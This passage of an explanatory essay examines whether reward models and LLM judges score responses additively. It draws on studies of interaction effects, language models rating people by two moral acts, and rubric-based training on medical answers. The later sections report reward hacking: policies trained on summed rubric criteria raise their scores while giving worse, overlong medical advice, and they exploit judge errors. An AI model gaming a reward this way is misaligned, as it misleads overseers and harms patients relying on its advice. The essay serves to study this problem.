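The ratio that Chen and colleagues use is less prone to this error than R-squared because it involves training a policy on the approximation. If the policy had moved to combinations that the reward model scores badly, the ratio would have fallen. But the training runs lasted at most 500 steps, and a policy may need longer to find a rare combination. The ratio also compares the formula only with the reward model. If the reward model fails to mark down answers that combine the two medicines, the ratio does not penalize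 a formula for making the same mistake.

### What networks learn first

A reward model could easily miss an exception that depends on a combination of parts, because a rule that ignores the combination already fits nearly all of the training data. Learning the exception improves the fit very little. Research on the order in which networks learn gives another reason to expect reward models to have trouble with some interactions.

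Interactions can involve more than two inputs. By Tsang and colleagues' definition, three inputs interact if the output can't be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one of the three. The order of an interaction is the number of inputs it involves.

In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) studied this in small language models. They made simplified copies of a collection of simple stories, using networks whose depth limits how many tokens can be in any interaction they learn. The copies contained interactions among at most 3, 9 or 33 tokens. The text in the simplest copy sounds right for a few words at a time but makes no sense, as in "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

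They then trained an ordinary four-layer model on the original stories and tested it on the copies during training. Its error on the 3-token copy hardly improved after 10,000 training steps. On the 9-token copy it levelled off after about 30,000 steps, and on the 33-token copy it was still falling at 100,000. A small GPT-style model also learned the low-order interactions first. The copies may not be perfect samples of what the special networks learned, and both models were tiny by current standards. But the same pattern has appeared in other networks. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which also covers language models specifically, presents it as a general finding about how networks train.

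Interactions that a network learns late also tend to be less reliable. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, trained two copies of an image classifier on separate halves of a dataset and checked which effects appeared in both. Over 70% of the effects of a single part of the image did, compared with about 33% of interactions among six parts. After 8 of 256 passes through the data, the classifier relied mostly on single parts and pairs. Interactions among more parts grew later, as the network began to overfit. Training for longer is therefore not a simple way to get the missing interactions, because many of the late ones reflect chance patterns in the training data.

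Fine-tuning of language models seems to follow a related course. According to *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), it briefly removes unreliable interactions, then mostly adds new high-order ones that are also unreliable. Developers also make reward models by fine-tuning language models, though with a different training objective, so the same might happen there.

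The progression isn't always from simple to complex. Deng and colleagues measured how strongly pairs of inputs interact when the network can see different numbers of other inputs. The interactions were strong when it could see very few or nearly all of the others, and weak in between. The researchers attribute this to medium-sized contexts varying the most, which makes their training signal noisier. With ten other inputs, there are 252 ways to show five, but only one way to show none and one way to show all ten.

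Complexity may not be the real cause. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) raises the possibility that networks learn frequent patterns first, and that simple patterns happen to be more frequent in the data. The interaction between the two medicines is as simple as an interaction can be, because it involves only two recommendations, but it is very rare. If frequency is the cause, a reward model could learn many complicated interactions from common cases and still miss this one.

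None of these experiments measured a reward model. The direct test is to have a reward model score four versions of a response, one with neither component, two with one component each, and one with both, and then calculate the interaction from the scores.

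## Language models judging people by two acts

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, had ten language models rate acts one at a time and then rate people described by two of those acts. This let them check whether the rating of a pair followed from the ratings of its parts. The ten were general-purpose models, not reward models, and came from nine companies. They included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But developers train reward models on the judgments of such models, so any tendencies in how they combine parts can carry over.

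### Rating acts and people

The researchers collected 229 short descriptions of acts, about two-thirds of them from published psychology studies. The acts concern care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. A language model labeled each act on a scale from −2 (extreme wrong) to +2 (extreme virtue). Three people then labeled the acts independently, and their median label matched the model's for 207 of the 229.

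In the first stage, each of the ten models saw two people, each described by one act, and had to say which was morally better. Each made about 1,700 of these choices, and the researchers converted them into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. Every act starts at 1,000, and any two ratings imply a probability of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

This is the Bradley–Terry model in different units. After each comparison, the winner gains 32 × (1 − its probability of winning) points and the loser loses the same number. If two acts both have 1,000 points, the winner moves to 1,016 and the loser to 984. An act with 1,100 points should beat one with 1,000 about 64% of the time, so it gains about 12 points if it wins and loses about 20 if it loses.

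For the second stage, the researchers drew one act at random from each level except 0 in each of the five areas, for a total of 20 acts. They combined every two acts from different areas into a profile of one person, making 160 profiles. Each model answered the same question about 1,200 pairs of profiles, with every profile appearing 15 times. The models never saw the labels. The two stages produced 29,134 choices in total.

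### An extreme virtue and a minor wrong

For each model, Zhang and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a profile's rating from the sum of its two act ratings. On average the sum explained 73% of the variance in profile ratings, ranging from 56% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 80% for Qwen3.5-Flash. Ratings based on 15 comparisons are noisy, so the other 27% is not a measure of interactions between the acts.

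A sum can predict scores well without being the rule that produced them, so the 73% doesn't show that the models add. The same caution applies to the additive fits to reward models. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum warned about this problem decades ago in a paper on correlation as a measure of fit (Birnbaum, 1973). For example, if you multiply each of the numbers 1, 2 and 3 by each of the same three numbers, a weighted sum of the two factors accounts for 92% of the variation in the nine products.

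The researchers therefore compared profiles with nearly the same sum but different contents. Profiles in one group combined an extreme virtue with a minor wrong. For example, one person pulled a stranger and a baby from a burning vehicle, and also had drinks with a colleague during work hours without the boss knowing. Profiles in the other group combined two minor virtues, such as enforcing a rule and giving a homeless person a spare sandwich. The average sums were 2,119 and 2,120, so a judge that added up the act ratings should have rated the groups about equally.

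In fact, the first group averaged 1,098 and the second 1,063. The 35-point difference (95% interval 24.5 to 43.0), which the researchers call an extremity premium, was positive in all ten models. Under the Elo formula, a 35-point lead means winning about 55% of comparisons. This advantage is small, but 15 comparisons may be too few for the ratings to separate fully. Among the worse profiles, those with two minor wrongs ranked above those with an extreme wrong and a minor virtue, but their sums were less closely matched.

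### Could the measurement have produced the premium?

The fitted lines had an average slope of 0.86, so 100 extra points in the sum went with 86 extra points in the profile's rating. The shortfall could have come from the models or from the Elo procedure, which estimates both sets of ratings from limited data. To separate the two, the researchers wrote a synthetic judge, a program that took a model's act ratings as the true values, added them exactly, and always chose the person with the higher total. They ran it through both stages ten times for each model. The synthetic judge's true slope was 1 and the procedure estimated it as 0.97, so the procedure caused only a small part of the shortfall. Correcting for this raises the models' average slope to 0.89.

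However, a judge that multiplies every act's rating by 0.89 and adds the results is still adding, so a slope below 1 is not an interaction. For the synthetic judge, the researchers report the slope but not the extremity premium, which would have been a more direct check on the main result. The procedure could in principle create a premium, because when an act wins all its comparisons, the comparisons can't measure how far ahead it is, and its rating may be too low. But the premium rose to 42.6 points when the researchers dropped profiles containing acts that had won or lost every comparison, which makes that explanation less likely.

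The relation between sums and ratings might also be curved. If it is, two groups with the same average sum can have different average ratings. For example, sums of 0 and 4 have the same average as sums of 2 and 2, but if the rating is the square of the sum, the average ratings are 8 and 4. The researchers therefore replaced the line with a spline, a smooth curve fitted to the data. Measured from this curve, the premium was 35.4 points (11.4 to 54.2). When they compared only profiles with sums within 20 points of each other, it was 40.1 points.

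The spline bends the total but not the values of the individual acts, so the model could still be adding values that change when acts are paired. Suppose it rates an extreme virtue at 1,150, a minor virtue at 1,060 and a minor wrong at 970. The extreme virtue and the minor wrong then total 2,120, as do two minor virtues. If the extreme virtue counts as 1,185 whenever it is paired with another act, the first pair wins by 35 points even though the model is still adding.

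The study shows that these models' ratings of a person are not additive in their own ratings of the single acts. The premium alone doesn't establish an interaction in the strict sense, because the sum of a different set of act ratings could reproduce it. A stricter test would replace a minor virtue with an extreme one and check whether the improvement depends on the person's other act. The 160 profiles include the combinations needed for this test, but the analysis of the premium doesn't make the comparison.

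### Interactions that depend on the scale

Some interactions appear on one scale but not on another. In the first column of scores below, one part multiplies the score by 10 and the other multiplies it by 100. The last column repeats the scores for the two medicines that are dangerous together.

| Parts present | Product score | Logarithm of product score | Medicine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 0 |
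| First only | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 1,000 | 3 | −1 |
| Interaction | 891 | 0 | −3 |

Taking logarithms stretches the low end of the scale and compresses the high end without changing the order of the scores. It turns multiplication into addition, so the interaction of 891 becomes 0. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive.

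No such transformation works for the medicines, because stretching the scale can't change which of two scores is higher. The second medicine would need a positive value on its own and a negative value alongside the first, but it has only one value in a sum. The same argument applies to every interaction that reverses the sign of a part's effect.

Both kinds of interaction occur in medical data. In one study that Berrington de González and Cox discuss, people exposed only to smoking had 21.7 times the lung cancer risk of people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos. The risk was 10.2 times as high with asbestos alone and 43.1 times as high with both. Adding the two effects predicts about 31 and multiplying them predicts about 221. The result was statistically compatible with adding, but there is a clear interaction on a logarithmic scale. In another study, a certain type of hormone replacement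 therapy was associated with a 54% higher risk of endometrial cancer in women with a body mass index below 25, but a 33% lower risk in women with an index of 30 or more. No change of scale removes this reversal. Berrington de González and Cox describe reversals as relatively rare, but warn that counting only reversals as interactions would mean overlooking important removable ones.

The theory of conjoint measurement, which Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964, addresses this problem in general. It shows how to tell, from the ranking of the combinations alone, whether an additive score could have produced it. The medicines don't meet its simplest requirement, independence, which means that if one option ranks above another when both are paired with the same partner, it must do so with every partner.

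When each part has at least three options, there are further requirements. Let a1, a2 and a3 be the values of three options for the first part, and b1, b2 and b3 the values of three options for the second. Suppose the ranking of the combinations implies that:

a2 + b1 ≥ a1 + b2

a3 + b2 ≥ a2 + b3

Adding the two lines and canceling a2 and b2 gives:

a3 + b1 ≥ a1 + b3

If the actual ranking contradicts the last line, no additive score fits, even if no option ever reverses its effect.

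If a system only has to pick the single best output, a removable interaction does no harm as long as the additive score uses suitable ratings. For example, the option with the highest product also has the highest sum of logarithms. The scale matters when the system adds or averages over several outputs. The interaction in the museum is removable, since an additive score can rank the four kinds of room correctly. The additive scorer still went wrong because it had to total two rooms. Training a policy to raise its average reward depends on the scale in the same way. Sign-reversing interactions can lead to the wrong choice even when the system picks a single output, as with the medicines, but the extremity premium is not evidence of a reversal.

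### How people combine good and bad traits

Psychologists had already run similar tests on people. Norman Anderson (1965) asked whether people add or average when they form an impression of someone from a list of adjectives. He found that two very favorable adjectives made a better impression than the same two with two mildly favorable ones added, which fits averaging but not adding.

Averaging produces sign reversals in a part's effect when the number of parts can change. Adding an act rated 5 lowers the average from 8 to 7 for a person with two acts rated 8, but raises it from 2 to 3 for a person with two acts rated 2. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't distinguish adding from averaging, because every profile has two acts and the average is always half the sum.

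Their test of pairs closely resembles an earlier one in *Morality Judgments* (Birnbaum, 1972), which asked students to rate pairs of wrongs, such as pocketing a tip left for a waitress and poisoning a neighbor's dog. An additive model's predictions correlated at 0.94 and 0.95 with the average ratings in two experiments, but the ratings were consistently closer to the worse act than the model predicted. In the first experiment, 85 of the 100 participants showed the same pattern of interaction, and the pattern remained after Birnbaum rescaled the ratings.

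In later experiments, students rated how much they would like a person described by two adjectives. An order-preserving transformation of the ratings removed most of the interaction between adjectives, so either the impressions were non-additive or the students were using the rating scale unevenly. To distinguish between these explanations, Birnbaum (1974), in *The Nonadditivity of Personality Impressions*, had 195 students compare pairs of people directly. On a nine-point scale where 5 meant liking both equally, the preference for a loyal and understanding person over a malicious and understanding one averaged 7.58. The preference for a loyal and obnoxious person over a malicious and obnoxious one averaged 6.37. If the adjectives combined additively, replacing "malicious" with "loyal" would make the same difference in both cases. The impressions were therefore non-additive, even though transforming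 the original ratings could hide most of the interaction.

Birnbaum also found that a trait's effect on likability could change sign depending on the trait paired with it. An aggressive and honest person was more likable than a hesitant and honest one, but an aggressive and rude person was less likable than a hesitant and rude one. He proposed that an active trait can strengthen the other trait, as an adverb does. Someone who is aggressive and rude, for example, may act rudely more often.

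When Riskey and Birnbaum (1974) mixed good and bad deeds, the worst deed dominated and good deeds only partly made up for it. Johnson and Ahn (2021), in *Principles of moral accounting*, found the same partial offsetting in a series of nine studies, and the size of the good act made little difference. *Moral contamination* (2022) reports that a person's history can change how their good deeds look, but not their bad ones.

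If the worst act dominates, a person with an extreme virtue and a minor wrong should rank below a person with two minor virtues, but the models ranked the first person higher. This is not necessarily a contradiction, because some of the minor wrongs in the newer study are trivial, such as a college president singing a rival school's fight song. But the older experiments don't provide much support for the models' ranking either.

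### Kagan's additive fallacy

In "The Additive Fallacy" (1988), the philosopher Shelly Kagan criticized a common way of arguing in ethics, comparing two cases that differ in a single factor. In a famous example from James Rachels, one man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance. Another plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. Rachels judged the two men equally bad and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself.

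Kagan replied that such conclusions assume that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each factor. If factors combine in some other way, a factor can matter in one case and not in another. For example, doubling a value makes no difference when the value is 0. Similarly, killing an innocent stranger seems much worse than letting one die, but the difference may be small or absent if the person is trying to kill you.

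Stretching the scale can't remove this kind of interaction either when the difference vanishes completely. In a sum, a factor that changes the total in one case must change it in every case. An additive score therefore can't capture a component that has an effect in some settings and none in others, even if the effect never reverses.

Tests that infer a language model's values from its choices between single acts also assume that an act's worth in one comparison carries over to others. The extremity premium is evidence against this assumption, at least for the size of an act's effect. But we can reject addition without knowing which rule should replace it, and the models' rule could be non-additive and still wrong.

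### Models agree more than people do

To compare the models with people, Zhang and colleagues gave 25 participants a questionnaire that included ten selected pairs of profiles. All ten models rated the same profile higher in every pair. In five of the pairs, one profile had a much higher sum, such as two extreme virtues against two minor ones, and participants chose the profile the models rated higher in 91.2% of choices. The other five pairs tested the extremity premium, and participants agreed with the models in only 62.4% of choices (95% interval 48.8% to 76.0%). This interval includes 50%, so these choices don't differ reliably from an even split, although 56% to 72% of participants agreed with the models on each pair.

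These questions have no answer key, so the disagreement doesn't prove the models wrong. The profiles may be nearly equal in value, or people may disagree about what matters. But a reward model trained on the models' choices could learn a much firmer preference than people have. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a profile a lead of about 0.5 points if judges choose it 62.4% of the time, but the lead would be about 2.9 if an LLM judge chose it 95% of the time.

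Combining several LLM judges would probably not help much. The models' ratings of the 160 profiles had an average correlation of 0.94. Most of this came from agreement about the single acts, but the errors of the additive predictions were also correlated across models, at 0.57 on average. The models' ratings therefore tend to depart from addition on the same profiles, and averaging them would not remove the departures they share.

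The premium may also depend on the particular acts. All the profiles use the same 20 acts, and the intervals for the models' results reflect noise in the models' choices, not how the results would vary with different acts. One of the five "minor virtues" is volunteering to treat highly contagious patients during a deadly epidemic, which seems major. The premium was still 40.6 points after excluding the two acts on which the human labels differed from the original ones.

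Pooling choices can also hide inconsistency. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found that four of five models seemed to rank moral principles consistently when their answers were combined, but that some of these rankings matched none of the models' choices under the separate conditions. Elo ratings also pool choices, and they produce a ranking even when the choices are inconsistent.

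Each profile is also just two clear sentences with the morally relevant facts already picked out, so a model doesn't have to find those facts before combining them. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) found that this makes language models look more capable. None of the six models tested did significantly worse than non-expert humans on published moral scenarios, but several did significantly worse at identifying the relevant facts in new scenarios that buried them among irrelevant details.

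Finally, the two acts in a profile are unrelated, while the combinations that philosophers stress depend on how the parts are related. In Moore's example of wickedness and punishment, the punishment has to be for that wickedness. Johnson and Ahn tested a simpler relation by describing people who did something harmful and then something good. The good act earned more credit when it offset a similar harm. For example, a person who had littered got more credit for picking up trash in the same neighborhood than for mowing a neighbor's lawn. Johnson and Ahn had chosen related and unrelated good acts that people rated as about equally beneficial.

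A similar test for language models could describe a person who stole a wallet and later returned one, varying only whether it was the same wallet. Both versions contain one theft and one return, so a model that rates the two acts separately and adds the ratings would give them the same score.

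## Medical answers scored by separate criteria or as a whole

The study of moral acts tested how language models combine two facts about a person, but nobody trained a system to score well on those judgments. Research on medical advice has included this kind of training. In the most direct comparison so far, researchers trained the same model several times on the same written criteria and changed only how a judge turned the criteria into a score.

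### Rubrics as rewards

Medical advice can be good or bad in many ways at once, so a program can't check it as it would the final answer to a mathematics problem. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each training question, using a reference answer as a guide. Each criterion was labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. An LLM judge then used the rubric to score the policy's responses in one of two ways.

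In the summed version, the judge decides separately whether the response meets each criterion, and a formula adds up the weights of those it meets:

reward = (w1 × c1 + w2 × c2 + … + wk × ck) / (w1 + w2 + … + wk)

Here c is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In the whole-list version, the judge reads the same criteria and labels but gives the complete response a single rating from 1 to 10, so it evaluates the whole outcome with a checklist to consult.

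One training question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severely acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150, because rapid correction can do harm. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total of 5.3 points. An answer that applied the formula and used the patient's data correctly, but then recommended the full 780, would earn 1.7 points, or 32%. Adding up the points gives credit for correct arithmetic even though it doesn't help a patient who gets the wrong dose, whereas a judge rating the whole answer could give it a 1.

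Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with each kind of reward. They tested the results on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written criteria, and on a multiple-choice science exam. The whole-list version did best overall. On HealthBench, it scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a version trained on a judge's ratings of complete answers without a rubric. In a related experiment, the HealthBench score was 35.9% with whole-list ratings and 23.9% with ratings made without a rubric. Both judges gave the complete answer a single score, so the criteria themselves accounted for a large part of the improvement.

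However, GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and testing, and the HealthBench score is itself a weighted sum. If a policy had learned to exploit the judge or the weighted sum, the tests could have missed it.

### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used a second measure to look for that kind of damage. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B (about 4 and 8 billion parameters) for 300 steps. At each step, the model being trained wrote eight responses to each of 64 prompts, and a judge model, Doubao-mini, scored them. Training then made the model more likely to produce the responses that scored above the average for their prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from another company, graded the trained models.

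It graded them on two measures. Coverage is the HealthBench score on criteria written for each conversation. It resembles the training reward and is the number that published work usually reports. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that practicing clinicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. These criteria test whether the response gets the decision right for this user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

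Training the 4B model on summed criteria raised its coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the researchers repeated the training and tested the model during it, most of the fall came in the first 50 steps. The 8B model's appropriateness also fell, from 62.5 to 29.5.

In the clearest example, a user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The policy trained on summed criteria replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for this case. To meet the first, a response must recommend seeking care with suitable urgency, in wording that isn't so long or indirect that it distracts the user from going. To meet the second, it must either ask for the missing facts that decide whether this is an emergency or say what to do in each likely situation. A policy trained with the researchers' own method replied with 5,277 characters and met both.

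An answer's length matters because its parts affect each other. A sentence telling a parent to go to the hospital is less useful after two pages of general advice, and the advice may do harm if it delays the parent. An additive score gives each part the same credit however the answer is arranged.

### What whole-list scoring recovered

The researchers then trained the 4B model again with identically worded criteria, changing only how the judge combined them. In the grouped version, they sorted each list into two to five groups, and a response earned a group's weight only if it met every criterion in the group. In the whole-list version, the judge gave the response one rating from 1 to 10, as in the earlier study. Their own method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves and adds a condition that makes an answer fail the whole group. For example,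 ProRubric turned a 32-criterion rubric for a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident into four groups. An answer fails the emergency group if it presents the situation as non-urgent.

| Reward in training | Appropriateness | Share of the loss recovered | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | – | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Criteria summed | 26.0 | 0% | 32.1 | 11,700 |
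| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 32% | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one rating for the list | 36.7 | 38% | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 38% | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Summed training lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points, from 54.1 to 26.0. Whole-list scoring recovered 10.7 of those points, or about 38%, for a score of 36.7, which left a loss of 17.4. Another grader, GPT-5.6-luna, gave every policy much lower scores, but the share recovered was almost the same, at 37%. For the 8B model, the share was about 55%.

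This is good evidence for part of the common reply to the objection about adding up parts. With the same criteria and training algorithm, judging the whole instead of summing scores produced clearly better answers. Whole-list scoring even gave higher coverage than summed scoring, although coverage is itself a sum. But most of the loss in the 4B model remained, so summing can't have been its only cause.

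The training judge's standards may explain the remaining loss. Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as that judge, gave the untrained model 78.0 for appropriateness and the policy from whole-list training 77.8, so by its standards there was almost nothing left to recover. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores showed a loss of 17.4 points for the same policy. Training won't remove a fault that the judge doesn't penalize, even if the judge considers the whole answer.

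The untrained model is an imperfect standard, though, because its short, cautious answers do well on appropriateness but leave out much of what the conversation-specific criteria require. When judges compared pairs of answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model over the summed version in 66% of the pairs where it picked a winner, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. Against ProRubric, the untrained model won 33% of decided pairs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 80% with GPT-5.6-luna. Both judges' results suggest that summed training made the medical answers worse, but they conflict on whether ProRubric made them better or worse.

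No clinicians graded the trained policies. On a separate set of physician-labeled answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 on a measure of agreement with the physicians, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It did worst on criteria about response complexity (0.45 against 0.57), which is a weakness in a study of overlong answers.

### Why a sum rewards cheap criteria

Let p1, p2 and so on be the probabilities that the policy's response meets each criterion, and let W be the total weight. If all the weights are positive, the expected reward under a sum is:

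expected reward = (w1 × p1 + w2 × p2 + … + wk × pk) / W

The derivative with respect to p1 measures how much the reward rises when the policy gets slightly better at the first criterion. It is always w1 / W, regardless of how hard the criterion is or whether the response meets any of the others. If a correct decision about emergency care and a reminder to drink fluids have the same weight, the same improvement in either one raises the reward equally, and the reminder is much easier to learn.

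Grouping changes the incentive. Suppose a response meets each criterion independently of the others. The derivative for a criterion in a group is then:

(weight of the group / W) × (probability of meeting all the other criteria in the group)

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and the policy gets the emergency decision right in 10% of its responses and includes the reminder in 50%. If the criteria are summed, the derivative of the expected score with respect to either success rate is 0.1. If the two criteria form a group with a weight of 2 out of 10, the derivative is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for the reminder and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for the decision. Improving the reminder rate then raises the score a fifth as much as improving the decision rate by the same amount. Group scores are still added together, however, so a policy can make up for failing one group by doing well on another.

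The researchers also checked these incentives without training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how each reward changed, in points out of 100.

| Edit to the answer | Criteria summed | Same criteria in groups | One rating for the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 |
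| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When scores for separate criteria were summed, merely naming something raised the total more than any other edit in the table, and adding an unnecessary test did not lower it. Whole-list scoring mostly fixed both problems. But deleting the most important advice lowered the whole-list score by only 1.2 points, about as much as harmless rewording changes it. Other sentences may sometimes have implied the same advice, but a judge that treated the key decision as essential to the whole answer should still have lowered the score more. The judge was able to take that dependence into account, but its scores showed little sign that it did.

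### Length, KL penalty and weights

When the researchers halved the maximum length for summed training, the answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose only from 26.0 to 27.1, so writing too much doesn't seem to be the main reason for the low score.

A KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting version, didn't solve the problem either. Appropriateness was 25.8 with β at 0.005 and 27.9 with β at 0.01. Raising β to 0.04 avoided most of the damage, with appropriateness at 49.3, but it did so by preventing most of the learning. Coverage was only 28.4, and the answers were nearly as short as before training.

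The researchers also tripled the weights of critical criteria, set those of duplicates and formatting rules to zero, and made unnecessary tests count against the answer. Appropriateness was 25.3, slightly lower than with the original weights. This was only one set of weights, and a much larger weight on the key decision might have worked better.

Strict all-or-nothing grouping was not essential. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit within groups reached 36.3, and one that treated the entire rubric as a single group reached 36.9. In both versions, as in whole-list scoring, no original criterion earns points by itself.

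### A weaker effect in science

The researchers repeated the comparison in other fields, using four general criteria for appropriateness, such as whether the response deals with the main request first and avoids repetition. Training on summed criteria lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in everyday dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in creative writing.

Whole-list scoring recovered about three-quarters of the loss in dialogue but only 16% (1.8 points) in science. In two of the three science runs, the difference from summed scoring was too small to distinguish from zero. ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, but it also rewrites the criteria, so its advantage doesn't come from aggregation alone.

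The science criteria are harder to satisfy by just naming the right concept. One requires deriving a threshold energy, for example. Naming an item lowered the summed reward by an average of 0.8 points in science but raised it by 7.3 in medicine. Adding correct but unrequested material still raised the science reward by 10.8 points, which gave the policy an incentive to write more. The science rubrics also averaged only 7.5 criteria, compared with 27 to 32 in the other fields, so it is unclear from this experiment whether the subject or the style of rubric made the difference.

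It isn't clear that the science answers got worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the policy from summed training in 262 of 300 comparisons without a rubric, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of the pairs it could decide. DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to have given the extra completeness more weight than the added length.

### Criteria that nobody wrote down

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had already found that rubric training can raise scores while lowering quality, but they gave a different explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using summed criteria as the reward. Even when the training judge was strong, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model improved mainly on completeness and on criteria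 for whether something is present, but got worse in factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. They blame rubrics that leave important failures unspecified. If no criterion penalizes a false or irrelevant paragraph, training doesn't discourage the model from writing one.

An experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also supports this explanation, although the paper puts more weight on aggregation. The researchers added one criterion to every medical rubric, requiring the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With summed scoring, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. With whole-list scoring, appropriateness rose from 36.7 to 44.1. Some improvement was to be expected, because the new criterion is close to what the appropriateness measure tests. But whole-list scoring and the new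 criterion together recovered 64% of the original loss, far more than either alone, which suggests that summing and the missing criterion were partly separate problems.

The added criterion also makes the two kinds of scoring less distinct, because it requires a judgment of the whole response, like the coherence objective in the earlier study of reward models. Developers can use such criteria to include some interactions in an additive score, provided they know which ones matter.

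### The case for separate criteria

*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) argues that separate scores make a better training signal, first because they allow partial credit. Early in training, nearly every response may be bad, and a pass-or-fail judgment of the whole doesn't distinguish the bad responses that are closest to good ones. In the medical experiment, when the researchers treated the entire rubric as a single pass-or-fail item, about two-thirds of the groups of eight responses got identical rewards, so the policy learned nothing from them. A rating from 1 to 10 also allows partial credit, but it doesn't show what earned it.

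Their second reason is clearer credit assignment. When the reward is a weighted sum, the difference between two responses' rewards is the sum of their weighted differences on each criterion, so a developer can see which criteria caused it. This helps the training algorithm less, because it still receives only the total. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a drawback of rubrics, since combining many judgments into one number hides the individual judgments.

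The third reason is that averaging reduces noise. If each of M equally weighted verdicts has an independent random error with variance τ², the variance of the error in the average is:

τ² / M

Averaging the verdicts on 25 criteria cuts the typical error to a fifth of a single verdict's, but Bhattarai and colleagues note that errors the verdicts share don't average out. Mahmoud and colleagues found many such errors when they classified 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that three stronger models all rejected. The same few mistakes recurred, and in a third of the cases the criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer with only one. This is also a problem for grouped scoring, which relies on the judge to notice that part of a requirement is missing.

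Separate criteria can also make judges more accurate. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge that chose the better of two existing responses. On all six test sets, summing its verdicts on carefully constructed criteria matched people's preferences more often than asking it for an overall judgment, by between 1 and 10 percentage points. Rubrics written in one step from the question alone did worse than overall judgment on three of the six sets, so the quality of the criteria matters a lot. The comparison doesn't include a judge that reads good criteria and then makes an overall judgment.

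There is also evidence that rubrics make training safer. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that overoptimization comes mainly from failing to distinguish excellent responses from merely great ones. They report that rubrics designed to make this distinction substantially reduce overoptimization.

Motwani and colleagues' results are further evidence against the idea that adding is always harmful. For each criterion, a judge compares a response with the policy's other responses to the same prompt, and the reward is a weighted sum of the response's win rates. The researchers introduce the criteria one at a time and give half of the weight to the newest. On the clinicians' consensus questions in HealthBench, where the earlier medical policies did badly, their trained model improved on the original by 25.4%. The reward still adds up separate criteria, but it differs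 from a checklist sum in several ways, and we can't tell which of them helped.

### An accurate judge can be a bad target

Qian and colleagues also tested whether the way verdicts are added up affects a judge's accuracy. They kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and compared four ways of weighting them, with and without a hierarchy of topics. The largest difference from a plain weighted list was 1.7 percentage points. They concluded that aggregation adds little once the criteria are good.

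The two studies measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the medical results, where aggregation changed appropriateness by more than 10 points. All four schemes that Qian and colleagues tested weight separate verdicts, so their study doesn't cover grouped or whole-list scoring. More importantly, their judges chose between existing responses. In most such pairs, the better response probably meets more of the criteria, so almost any reasonable formula will score it higher. Training, by contrast, pushes a policy toward the rare responses that the formula scores too highly, as in the earlier example of the two medicines.

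Mahmoud and colleagues tracked this change during training. Beforehand, their weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 82.9% of the medical criteria. Every 25 training steps, they checked the criteria that this judge had newly credited. All three stronger models rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, which had agreed with the panel 92.1% of the time, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%. A better judge therefore prevented much of the exploitation, but the comparisons without a rubric showed that it couldn't make up for criteria missing from the rubric.

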